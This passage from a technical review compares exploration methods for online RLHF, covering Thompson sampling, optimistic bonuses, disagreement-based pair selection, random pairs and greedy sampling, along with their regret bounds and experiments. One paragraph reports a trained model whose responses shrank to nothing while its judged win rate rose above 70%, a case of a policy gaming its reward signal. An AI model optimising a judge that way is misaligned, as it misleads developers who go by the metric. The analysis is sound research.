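A variant draws reward functions around zero instead of around the estimate, so it doesn't use what it has learned until the end. Its regret during learning can be very high, but the shortfall of its final policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Another version collects comparisons in large batches and uses experimental design to pick the informative ones. When tested with artificial preferences on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it did about as well as a program with access to the true reward.

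In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove a result that is not limited to linear models. They show that Thompson sampling has Bayesian regret of order √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the complexity of the functions it has to learn. One of these factors is the Bellman eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times in a row that a learner that has fitted all previous situations can still be wrong about a new one. The proof assumes that the set of functions the program considers contains the true one, and that working backwards from future rewards to present ones never takes a function outside that set. Nobody has shown that a large language model meets these conditions and has a dimension small enough for the bound to be useful.

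Wu and Sun, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues in their basic method, and Li and Yan in their optimistic method all compare the latest policy with the one from the previous round. Wu and Sun point out that two responses from a single policy become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic. Using the older policy also simplifies their proof, because that policy does not depend on the current round's noise.

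### How the guarantees compare

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. "Linear" means that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

| Method | Proved for | Growth of regret | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | Linear rewards, single responses | √T, but with exponential factors | Worst case |
| Previous policy as opponent (Li and Yan) | One prompt, finite list of responses | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | Worst case |
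| Feel-good Thompson sampling (Li and colleagues) | Linear rewards, single responses | d√T | Worst case |
| Noise in rewards and values (Wu and Sun) | Linear rewards and environment | d³√T | Worst case |
| Randomly drawn rewards (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | Linear rewards, general environment | d^(3/2)√T | Worst case |
| Thompson sampling (Feng and Fu) | General functions | √T × complexity | Bayesian average |

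The regret for VPO and for Li and Yan's method includes the KL penalty, while the regret for the other methods counts only reward, so the rates in the rows are not strictly comparable.

Many of these bounds hide a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The constant comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the information in a choice depends on the slope of the logistic function. The inverse of that slope is about 5 at a reward gap of 1, 150 at a gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10. The bound for feel-good Thompson sampling contains a factor of 10e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 1,500 when B = 5. Algorithms may do far better in practice, because they seldom need to know exactly how bad a terrible response is.

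The number of features is a bigger problem. Suppose a language model's responses have 512 features and the program collects 25,600 comparisons. Then d√T is about 82,000, or more than 3 points of regret per comparison, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Bringing d/√T below 0.1 would take about 26 million comparisons, or 13 billion with d^(3/2) in place of d. These figures are useful for comparing algorithms on hard problems, but they are almost no help in predicting how a chatbot's training will go.

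The computational case for randomness is also weaker for chatbots than for robots. A program with sixteen candidate responses can calculate a bonus for all 120 pairs almost instantly. Measuring the uncertainty is harder, and both optimistic and randomised methods need to do it, the former to get a width and the latter to get a posterior to sample from. Most of the theorems do not cover Thompson sampling with an ensemble, because it only approximates the posterior. VPO and XPO do not measure uncertainty explicitly, so they risk choosing uninformative pairs.

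### A bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to bring the width formula back into language-model training. Their method, DEPO, takes the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model, averages it over the response and compresses it to 512 numbers. It uses these as φ, updates V after each comparison and calculates a width b for each pair. It then adds the following bonus to the DPO objective for each past comparison, where y′ is one of the two responses:

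α × σ(β log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] + b).

This mainly protects responses that training has made less likely. Suppose the term before b has fallen to −2 for some response. The bonus pushes that response's probability back up with a strength proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.105 at −2. If little data covers that pair and b is 2, the slope rises to 0.25. But for a response whose probability hasn't changed, the same b would reduce the slope from 0.25 to 0.105, so uncertainty doesn't always increase the push.

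The paper proves that regret, measured in win probabilities, grows in proportion to d√T in the worst case, with a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. For data that covers every direction of the feature space, it gives a second bound, √(dT/γ), where γ is the minimum average coverage in any direction. This bound never improves on the first by more than constant or logarithmic factors, although the paper presents it as an improvement. The paper assumes that ψ has a length of at most 1, so average coverage can reach γ in all d directions only if γ is at most 1/d. When γ is 1/d, √(dT/γ) equals d√T, and smaller values of γ make it larger.

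The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each of DEPO, online DPO, XPO and POPO. POPO is an optimistic method designed to avoid exponential dependence on the reward range. The reward model that chose the winners in training also produced the figures in the last two columns. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a separate automated test of chat quality.

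| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate, general prompts | Average reward, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 91.2% | −0.02 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 91.6% | 0.64 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 92.4% | 0.60 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 92.8% | 0.66 |

DEPO came first on all three measures, but its lead over the other optimistic methods was small. Online DPO, which has no exploration bonus, was less than two percentage points behind on win rate. DEPO's comparisons were also more varied than DPO's. The ten most common directions in feature space accounted for 59% of the variation between paired responses, compared with 69% for DPO. In a programming experiment with another model, where test cases decided the winner, DEPO solved 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO and 15.2% for XPO. On hard problems, DEPO solved 9.7%, DPO 8.7% and XPO 9.4%.

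The team also varied where the responses came from. When both came from the current policy, the win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the original reference model, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was −2.63. These results fit Li and Yan's warning about weak opponents, but the experiment didn't test their remedy, which is to compare the current policy with the previous one.

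DEPO's advantage depends heavily on α, the weight of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues tried four values, and the table shows results for the best. On general prompts, the other three gave average rewards between −0.57 and −1.33, all worse than online DPO with no bonus.

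## Choosing the most informative pair, and comparing it with random pairs

Thompson sampling and optimistic rules both favour responses that might be the best. Variance-maximising selection, also called infomax, ignores quality. It shows the rater the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the plausible reward functions, because the rater's choice should correct the reward model the most.

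The rule is a kind of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) traces the use of disagreement to query by committee, a method from 1992 in which people label the examples that a group of models disagrees about. Active preference learning applies the same idea to comparisons. The usual baseline is a uniformly random pair, which takes almost no computation to choose and is surprisingly hard to beat.

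### Measuring disagreement

With an ensemble of reward models, or of small heads on one language model, the program works like this:

1. Draw N candidates from the policy.
2. For each pair of candidates and each head k, calculate the predicted chance that the first response wins, p_k = σ(r_k(first) − r_k(second)).
3. Calculate the variance of p_k across the heads.
4. Show the pair with the largest variance.

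Nothing after step 1 is random, as long as the program uses every head. If all the heads predict 50% for a pair, the variance is zero because they agree. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 40 percentage points. A single choice between the two responses will then be strong evidence against half of the heads.

The earlier beliefs about A, B and C had means of 0, 0.2 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. They give these figures:

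| Pair | Average predicted chance that the first wins | Standard deviation of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 3.5 points |
| A and C | 60% | 20.2 points |
| B and C | 64% | 19.6 points |

The rule therefore selects A and C, whereas double Thompson sampling usually pairs C with B, the current leader. The pair A and C ranks narrowly above B and C because A's estimated reward is closer to C's. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where two rewards are equal, so uncertainty about the gap changes the prediction most there. The choice of opponent matters little here, since either pair would test C.

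In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples from real text, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would show at most which wording they preferred. In another example, a question about an article on the gold standard, the lowest-variance pair made the same statement in almost the same words, while the highest-variance pair supported the same conclusion with different reasoning.

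### Comparisons spent on bad responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues raised the main objection to the rule in 2024: it can use comparisons on responses already known to be poor.

Suppose the candidates are A, B and two bad responses, D and E, whose rewards have means of −3 and standard deviations of 0.5. Neither D nor E has any realistic chance of being better than B. The rule still picks D and E to compare, because the heads disagree most about that pair, with predictions that vary by 16 points. Their predictions for D against B vary by only about 2 points, because every head predicts an easy win for B. If D and E are equally bad, it takes about 200 comparisons for the disagreement about them to fall below the disagreement about A and B.

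A language model rarely gets the same prompt 200 times, so in practice the wasted comparisons between bad answers would be spread over many prompts. Ranking D and E doesn't help a program that uses the reward model only to pick the best response, but it may help one that also uses low-ranked responses in training.

### Mixed results in 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that random pairs did better than pairs chosen by disagreement on some tasks. They averaged results over five runs on each simulated robot task, with 700 choices per run, and three runs on each Atari game, usually with 5,500 choices per run. A program made these choices and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

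The team said they would ideally have chosen queries by expected value of information, which counts only information that would improve later decisions, but they left this for future work.

With only three reward models, the measure of disagreement was also very noisy. If the models' predictions were independent draws from a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them would have a standard error as large as the variance itself. The error falls to 47% of the variance with ten models and 14% with a hundred. The 2017 result is therefore weak evidence against choosing by disagreement in general, though it does show that choosing by disagreement among three models can do worse than choosing at random.

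### A larger test with Gemma

Asghari and colleagues tested the rule on a much larger scale in March 2026. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Their prompts came from an internal Google training collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for adjusting the methods and 1,000 for final evaluation.

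They compared four training schemes:

| Scheme | Source of responses | Pair shown to the rater | How often the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Most recently retrained policy | Two random responses | Every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Current policy | Two of 16 responses, picked at random | Every 64 choices |
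| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of 16 with the most disagreement | Every 64 choices |

In the information-directed scheme, one main reward network trains the policy. The hundred smaller networks only select comparisons, and training them does not change the language model beneath them.

The policy learns from predicted choices. If the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of beating another, the training signal is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23 for the first and −0.23 for the second, plus the small constant that prevents collapse. After each batch of 64 choices, the program trains the policy in this way on the pairs that the rater saw and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. It then generates sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts and, without asking the rater, trains on the highest against the lowest and the second highest against the second lowest.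 Each batch of 64 choices therefore supports training on 128 prompts.

The experiment measured success by the simulated rater's average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's. The information-directed scheme needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline scheme with 200,000. The prompts were far more varied than in most earlier work, but the same simulated rater provided the choices and judged the results, so the reduction might be different with people. The experiment would also be hard to repeat, because the paper deliberately leaves out some of the necessary detail.

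### The thousandfold projection

The abstract also predicts that a million choices under the new scheme would match a billion under the offline one. This comes from extending two fitted curves. Asghari and colleagues assumed that the win rate after n choices follows

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

and fitted a and b separately for each scheme.

Under this formula, the number of offline choices needed to match the new scheme grows as a power of the number of choices the new scheme uses. For 20,000 choices to match 200,000 offline ones and a million to match a billion, the power must be about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, a million choices would match about 230 million, and the gain would be 230 times instead of 1,000. The 1,000-fold figure is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the slopes.

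The thousandfold saving is a guess based on a long extrapolation, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured. With 200,000 training prompts, the projection extends the new scheme's curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both schemes would eventually reach a 100% win rate. The projection would fail if either levelled off sooner, as all the curves did in the 2024 experiment.

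### How much comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold saving comes from both online training and pair selection. The online scheme helps to separate their effects, because it also samples sixteen responses from the current policy but shows the rater a random two. Online training explains the difference between the offline and online schemes, and pair selection explains most or all of the remaining difference.

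Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they give a multiple only for the two together. The tenfold reduction in data therefore cannot be attributed to choosing informative pairs alone. Updating the policy often provides part of it, even when pairs are picked at random.

The comparison between the last two schemes is fairly direct. The online scheme's main reward network is a single linear layer, while the information-directed scheme's has two hidden layers. But the team found that the larger network didn't help the other schemes, so it probably doesn't explain the gain.

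However, the selected pairs train the reward model and also train the policy directly. An informative pair usually contains two responses that differ in substance, which may make it a better training example for the policy, whatever the reward model learns from it. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of any improvement in the reward model.

### Why the team's preferred rule may have changed

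Double Thompson sampling was not among the four schemes, which is surprising because it had clearly beaten infomax in the 2024 experiment. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the switch to infomax, and its results don't show that infomax is now better. Several changes to the system could have helped infomax, though.

In the 2024 experiments, the language model never changed, so it kept writing the same kinds of bad response, and infomax could keep choosing them for comparison. In the 2026 experiments, the policy learned from each batch. It wrote fewer responses like D and E, and kept producing new kinds of response that the reward model was uncertain about. A changing policy may therefore partly recreate the conditions of the early rounds in 2024, when everything was uncertain and infomax did well.

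The 2024 program used its reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, so it needed accurate scores only near the top. The 2026 policy also trained on the lowest-scoring responses, and a mistake about which response was worst would have affected its training.

Better uncertainty estimates may also have helped. In 2024 the program estimated the variance for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 candidates, using 30 draws among ten heads, then chose the pair with the largest estimate. The largest of many noisy estimates is often much too high, so the program may have chosen some pairs because of noise. A hundred heads and only 120 pairs would have made this much less common. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it never estimates a variance.

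The change in the policy seems the most important of these, because it addresses the main objection to infomax. But this is speculation until someone runs both rules in the same online system.

### Random pairs in online DPO

A month later, a second test, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared random pairs with an active rule in online DPO, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples each. The team first fine-tuned each model on good responses, then ran 625 steps of online DPO. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5.

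The table shows how often GPT-5 judges preferred the trained model's response to the fine-tuned starting model's.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
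| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random pairs did better in all six comparisons. In two of them, the active rule left the model slightly worse than it was at the start. With the other judges, neither rule had a consistent advantage.

The team thinks a random pair is informative enough because the current policy already writes relevant and varied responses. Modern models also learn so much before preference training that clever selection may add little.

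The active rule was also about 20 times slower than using random pairs. One cycle of collecting data and updating the policy took 181 seconds on a single chip, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. That is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels almost instantly, but it might be acceptable if experts had to read long responses.

This figure doesn't apply to the Gemma experiment, where the online scheme with random pairs also generated sixteen responses per prompt and scored them all for policy training. Infomax added only the computation needed to run and train the hundred small networks.

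### When active selection prevented collapse

The active rule's one apparent advantage was in preserving accuracy on standard benchmarks when the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness. With a judge called Beaver, random pairs reduced accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points over three runs, whereas accuracy rose by 0.1 points under the active rule. With DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and by 0.4 points under the active rule.

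A few runs failed badly, but the averages don't show it. With Beaver, the standard deviation across the three runs was 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run losing about 30 points and two losing almost nothing. *Random Is Hard to Beat* describes one such failure in a Gemma model trained with Beaver. The model's average response to 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%, so a developer watching only the win rate would have thought that training was going well.

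Three runs per setting are too few to show that the active rule prevents collapse. If one run in three collapsed under either rule, all three runs with the active rule would still avoid collapse by chance about 30% of the time. The pattern is more convincing across settings, because a Llama model also had large losses with random pairs on the harmlessness task but not with the active rule.

But the benefit disappeared on general instructions. Three combinations of model and judge lost more than 9 points on average under the active rule, and three did with random pairs. Gemma with a judge called Skywork was in both groups. With DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama model lost 9.4 points under the active rule but gained 1.1 with random pairs. The active rule may help fragile models on some tasks, but using a better judge or stopping early would be a more obvious remedy.

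### Two meanings of "active"

*Random Is Hard to Beat* and the Gemma experiment both compare active selection with random pairs, but their active rules are very different. The DPO rule uses no ensemble and never measures disagreement. It has two stages:

1. For each prompt, generate M responses and estimate the policy's entropy as −(1/M) × Σ log π(response). Keep the prompts with the highest values.
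2. From those prompts, pick the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO calculates from the policy and the reference model.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's responses are, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty about rewards. It can be high because there are many good ways to write a poem, even if the program can predict exactly which poems people like. With this formula, entropy also tends to be higher for longer responses, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

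The second stage is even less suited to gathering information, because it favours pairs with a large reward gap, where the policy's implicit reward already predicts a clear winner. If the gap is 3, the predicted chance of winning is 95%, and the rater will usually confirm it. Infomax would show such a pair only if the heads disagreed about the gap. The fact that random pairs beat this rule is a reason for caution about one published method, but it is little evidence about choosing pairs by disagreement. The paper lists testing only one active rule among its limitations, along with using small models and only two sources of prompts.

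Melikidze and colleagues tested disagreement more directly, with a dataset they also built using a rule called InfoMax. Training on its pairs with DPO improved average benchmark scores by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. For training a reward model, the improvements were 0.297 with InfoMax and 0.278 with random pairs, a difference just below what the team considers meaningful. Selecting pairs by uncertainty therefore didn't harm the reward model, but it made the data worse for DPO.

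This rule still differs from infomax, the rule in the Gemma experiment. It picks the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities and, like the team's version of double Thompson sampling, treats the rewards of different responses as independent. Suppose two responses are near-copies, and each has an uncertain reward with a standard deviation of 1. Every head scores them almost equally, so infomax gives the pair a variance close to zero. With ranges one standard deviation either side of the mean, the other rule puts the chance that one beats the other anywhere from 12% to 88%, and is likely to show the pair. Near-copies may be uncommon among responses from 30 different models, so this difference probably explains only part of the poor result. The team also trained on a fixed dataset, whereas the Gemma policy kept changing.

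### Why near-ties may matter more

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, questions whether the widest uncertainty is the right target. The goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair of a fixed pool, using as few labels as possible. Each pair has d known features, and the reward gap is a weighted sum of them.

For this purpose, a pair is finished once its confidence interval for the reward gap no longer includes zero. If the interval runs from 1 to 5, the first response is almost certainly better, and measuring the gap more precisely is a waste. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the program still doesn't know which response is better, even though the interval is narrow. The paper's practical rule shows the pair with the highest

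half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|.

The score is positive only when the interval includes zero, and it measures how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude it.

The next table applies three rules to three pairs. The half-width is two standard deviations, and bold marks the pair each rule would select.

| Pair | Reward gap (mean ± standard deviation) | Size of the gap | Standard deviation of the predicted chance | Half-width minus gap |
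|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner, much data | 4 ± 0.1 | **4** | 0.2 points | −3.8 |
| Probable winner, little data | 3 ± 1 | 3 | **6.8 points** | −1 |
| Near-tie, some data | 0.1 ± 0.15 | 0.1 | 3.7 points | **0.2** |

The DPO rule's second stage picks the pair with a clear winner, infomax picks the pair with little data, and the new rule picks the pair that is nearly tied. Although researchers describe all three as active preference learning, they select different kinds of pairs, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

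The paper also works out how many labels the task requires. Suppose λ gives the share of comparisons that go to each pair, and v(λ) is the resulting variance of a pair's estimated gap, multiplied by the total number of comparisons. After t comparisons, the estimate has an error of about √(v(λ)/t). This must be smaller than the true gap, so t has to exceed roughly v(λ)/gap². The hardest pair sets the total, and the best allocation makes that total as small as possible:

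ρ* = min over λ of [max over pairs of v(λ)/gap²].

A second algorithm in the paper approximates this allocation without knowing the true gaps. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is ρ* times logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that is reliable on all such problems. ρ* is at most 2.8 times the main quantity in that bound if no true gap exceeds 3, and at most about 19 times if gaps can reach 5.

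Suppose d unrelated pairs all have a true gap of 1, except for one near-tie with a gap of ε. A rule that chooses pairs only by uncertainty spreads its comparisons almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them. The near-tie rule stops comparing the easy pairs once it has settled them, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

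The guarantee is far from practical. The second algorithm begins with a warm-up phase, and for 100 pairs with 15 features and gaps of up to 1, the formula requires more than six million labels at 95% confidence. The team used 75 for a simulated problem of about that size.

In tests on Anthropic's preference dataset, the practical rule produced a reward model that predicted held-out choices more accurately than those produced by five alternatives, including random pairs. The reward models were linear, built on top of a fixed Gemma model, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. In a best-of-8 test, two other reward models also gave higher scores to the responses selected using the practical rule's reward model, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The training data came from real human choices, unlike in the experiments with simulated raters.

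The simulation also shows how focusing on near-ties can go wrong. One alternative method always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap, regardless of how uncertain that estimate was. The hard pairs all had similar features, so the method learned little about other features and settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

The theory aims to rank every pair of responses correctly, which is a narrower goal than training a chatbot. This means ranking bad responses as carefully as good ones, and deciding a near-tie between two good responses barely improves the answers users see. The theory also assumes a fixed pool of pairs, whereas an online policy keeps generating new responses. The paper leaves open how much a more accurate reward model improves the final language model.

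### Choosing prompts by disagreement

The rules so far decide which responses to compare, but some prompts may not need a rater at all. Singhal and colleagues use disagreement to make this decision. Their method, AERO, writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for its favourite. If a share p_j of the votes goes to response j, the disagreement is

vote entropy = −Σ p_j log p_j.

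The entropy of the models' votes is zero if every model picks the same response and 0.69 if the votes split evenly between two. Prompts with entropy above a threshold, which adapts to each batch, go to the rater. For the others, the ensemble labels a pair itself. Only the policy trains on these artificial labels, because the reward models would otherwise be learning from their own guesses.

The models vote only for the best response, so disagreement about D and E does not affect the score. AERO therefore avoids infomax's main weakness when it chooses prompts.

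For each prompt that goes to the rater, Thompson sampling picks the first response. The second is the one whose reward gap from the first varies most across the ensemble. The program first discards pairs whose average prediction across the models is close to a coin toss, roughly between 29% and 71%. With candidates A, B, D and E, it would reject A and B as too close and usually show B with D or E. This filter does the opposite of the advice to concentrate on near-ties. Removing it made only a small difference in the team's tests.

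The team compared AERO with online DPO and with SEA, the earlier agent that combines Thompson sampling with online training. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Model | Method | Labels from the rater | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Online DPO | 64,000 | 12.9 |
| | SEA | 45,300 | 14.2 |
| | AERO | 31,500 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.8 |
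| | SEA | 45,300 | 11.5 |
| | AERO | 27,300 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5 |
| | SEA | 27,300 | 44.4 |
| | AERO | 18,300 | 44.4 |

AERO matched or beat SEA with 30–40% fewer labels. On the two Llama models, the scores were practically equal, so AERO's benefit there was that it needed fewer labels. The 8-billion-parameter model had only one run per method.

To check that the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues also ran a version that sent the rater the same overall proportion of prompts, chosen at random. On the smaller Llama model, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels the two versions shared, and it did better in all three paired runs. Disagreement therefore helped to decide which prompts to label. No version of the experiment replaced the pair rule with random pairs, so it's unclear how much that rule contributed.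 The rater in these tests always gave the same answer to the same pair, which makes learning easier than it would be with people.

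## Whether a regularised policy explores enough by itself

Random pairs from the current policy are hard to beat, possibly because the KL penalty already makes the policy explore. If so, a program could do without bonuses, ensembles and Thompson sampling. It would train the policy on its current reward estimates and draw responses from it at random, which theorists call greedy sampling.

The argument has four steps:

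1. With a KL penalty, the best policy is random. It gives response y the probability π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is above zero wherever the reference probability is.
2. Every policy that the program might adopt has this form, so none of them can move further than a fixed ratio from the reference policy.
3. Any response that the reference policy can write therefore keeps turning up in comparisons, however low its estimated reward.
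4. Those comparisons correct the estimate, so no mistake lasts.

The fixed ratio follows directly from the formula. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). So does Z, because it is the average of that quantity over the reference policy's responses. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

With β = 1, training can at most make a response 2.7 times as likely as before or cut its probability to 37% of what it was.

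### Regret that grows with log T

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues proved a theorem based on this argument. In each round, their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then refits the rewards and the policy to all the choices so far.

They proved that after T rounds the regret is at most of order

exp(1/β) × d × log(NT/δ),

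where N is the number of reward functions the program considers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The complexity measure d is the eluder dimension, which reflects how often new pairs can surprise the program. They also proved a similar result for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as circular ones.

Logarithmic regret grows much more slowly than the usual √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The improvement arises because the penalised objective is flat near its peak, so a small error in the estimated rewards adds very little regret. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, one is better by 1 point, and β = 1. A program that estimates the gap as 1.2 has a regret of 0.0037 per round. If it estimates 1.1, the regret is 0.00095, so halving the error reduces the regret to about a quarter. Regret per round is therefore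 roughly proportional to the squared error, which shrinks roughly like 1/t as comparisons accumulate. Total regret then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is roughly log T.

Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses and β = 1. Greedy sampling and two strengths of optimism had regret curves of nearly the same shape, though greedy sampling was slightly worse by the end.

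This definition of regret counts only the learned policy's response, although the rater also sees a response from the reference policy in every round. If that response counted too, regret would grow in proportion to T whenever the reference policy was worse than the best one. Leaving out the reference policy's responses may be acceptable with paid raters, but users of a live product would be reading them.

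### How weak penalties affect the guarantee

The exponential factor makes the guarantee very sensitive to β. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) traces this factor through the proof for Bradley-Terry preferences and shows that the full factor is exp(2/β)/β. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

| β | Largest ratio to the reference policy, exp(1/β) | Full factor in the regret bound, exp(2/β)/β |
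|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |

A program of this kind can't lose more than 2 points per round, however badly it learns. The bound is therefore not useful for the first few billion comparisons with β = 0.1, and it never becomes useful with β = 0.02. These penalties are realistic, as Li and Yan note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best values for OpenAI's InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02.

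The penalty weight β means little without the scale of the rewards, because the exponent is the range of rewards divided by β. Rescaling the rewards doesn't avoid this problem, because halving both the rewards and β leaves the policy and the ratio unchanged, and halving the rewards alone strengthens the penalty.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the range of rewards also determines how often people prefer the best possible response to the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, they prefer it only 73% of the time. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the range is about 3, and the largest ratio at β = 0.1 rises from 22,000 to about 10 trillion. The table therefore makes greedy sampling look better than it would with this wider range.

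### Why the other response matters

Wu and colleagues left open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their sampling scheme gives some reason to think it is often far too pessimistic.

Suppose the reference policy generates each of the earlier responses A, B and C a third of the time, and C is the best but has lost its first comparison. With β = 0.02, the learned policy may give C a probability of about 2 in 10²², so in practice it will never generate C again. But the other response in each comparison always comes from the reference policy, which still generates C a third of the time. C is therefore soon compared again, regardless of the strength of the penalty.

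Besides the fixed ratio, there is a second limit on how far the policy can move, because no probability can exceed 1. No policy can therefore write C more than three times as often as this reference policy does. The very large ratios in the table matter only for responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes.

If both responses instead come from the current policy, as in ordinary online DPO, C is sampled only when that policy produces it, which now almost never happens. Xie and colleagues proved that in this case online DPO can stay well short of the best policy for a time that grows exponentially with 1/β. So a developer who relies on greedy sampling with a weak penalty should probably keep drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy.

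### Do the failures of optimism apply to greedy sampling?

Li and Yan proved their lower bounds for optimistic programs, which put a positive weight α on the optimism term. A greedy program has α = 0, so the proofs don't automatically apply to it.

In an example with one good response and two bad ones, both responses in each comparison come from the current policy, and the good one may never appear. The optimism term then gives this unseen response the lowest possible reward. Without that term, any reward for the unseen response fits the recorded choices equally well, so the outcome depends on the program's default.

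Suppose unseen responses have a default reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first round has a 22% chance of comparing the two bad responses with each other. Fitting that single result pushes the winner's reward to 1 and the loser's to 0. With β = 0.1, the good response then has a probability of 0.7% and turns up about once in 75 comparisons. With β = 0.02, it turns up about once in 36 billion. Until then, the program compares the winner with itself almost every time and learns nothing. The theorem doesn't apply here as stated, but a greedy program with a weak penalty can get stuck in much the same way. A high default reward for unseen responses, which is a kind of optimism, would prevent this.

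Li and Yan's example with a poor reference model is a closer match because it uses the same sampling scheme as Wu and colleagues. Its two good responses differ in reward by 2. Once both have won every comparison with the bad response the reference policy usually gives, ordinary fitting assigns them the same top reward, even without α. The policy then produces them equally often, for a regret of about 0.93 per round at β = 0.1.

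Until both responses have appeared, a greedy program again relies on a default. A default that favours the better response would favour the worse one if the two were swapped. The same failure therefore occurs under greedy sampling, though with a somewhat smaller probability.

The example doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound, however. It needs rewards that span at least 2 points, while the bound assumes a range of 1. With that range, the proven failure would last fewer than two rounds. The length of the failure also doesn't depend on β. This fits the idea that, when one response always comes from the reference policy, the main danger is a poor reference policy rather than a weak penalty.

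### When optimism has the better guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved a second bound for the same greedy program. It replaces the eluder dimension d with log T but keeps the exponential factor:

(1/β) × exp(2/β) × log T × log(NT/δ).

They also analysed an optimistic version, whose regret is at most of order d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithms. This bound has no exponential factor, so the greedy bound is better only when the penalty is strong enough that exp(2/β) × log T is smaller than d.

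For linear rewards with 512 features, d is roughly 512 × log T, so greedy sampling has the better guarantee only if β is above about 0.3. Developers usually choose a much smaller β. But this compares two upper bounds, and the method with the worse bound may still perform better.

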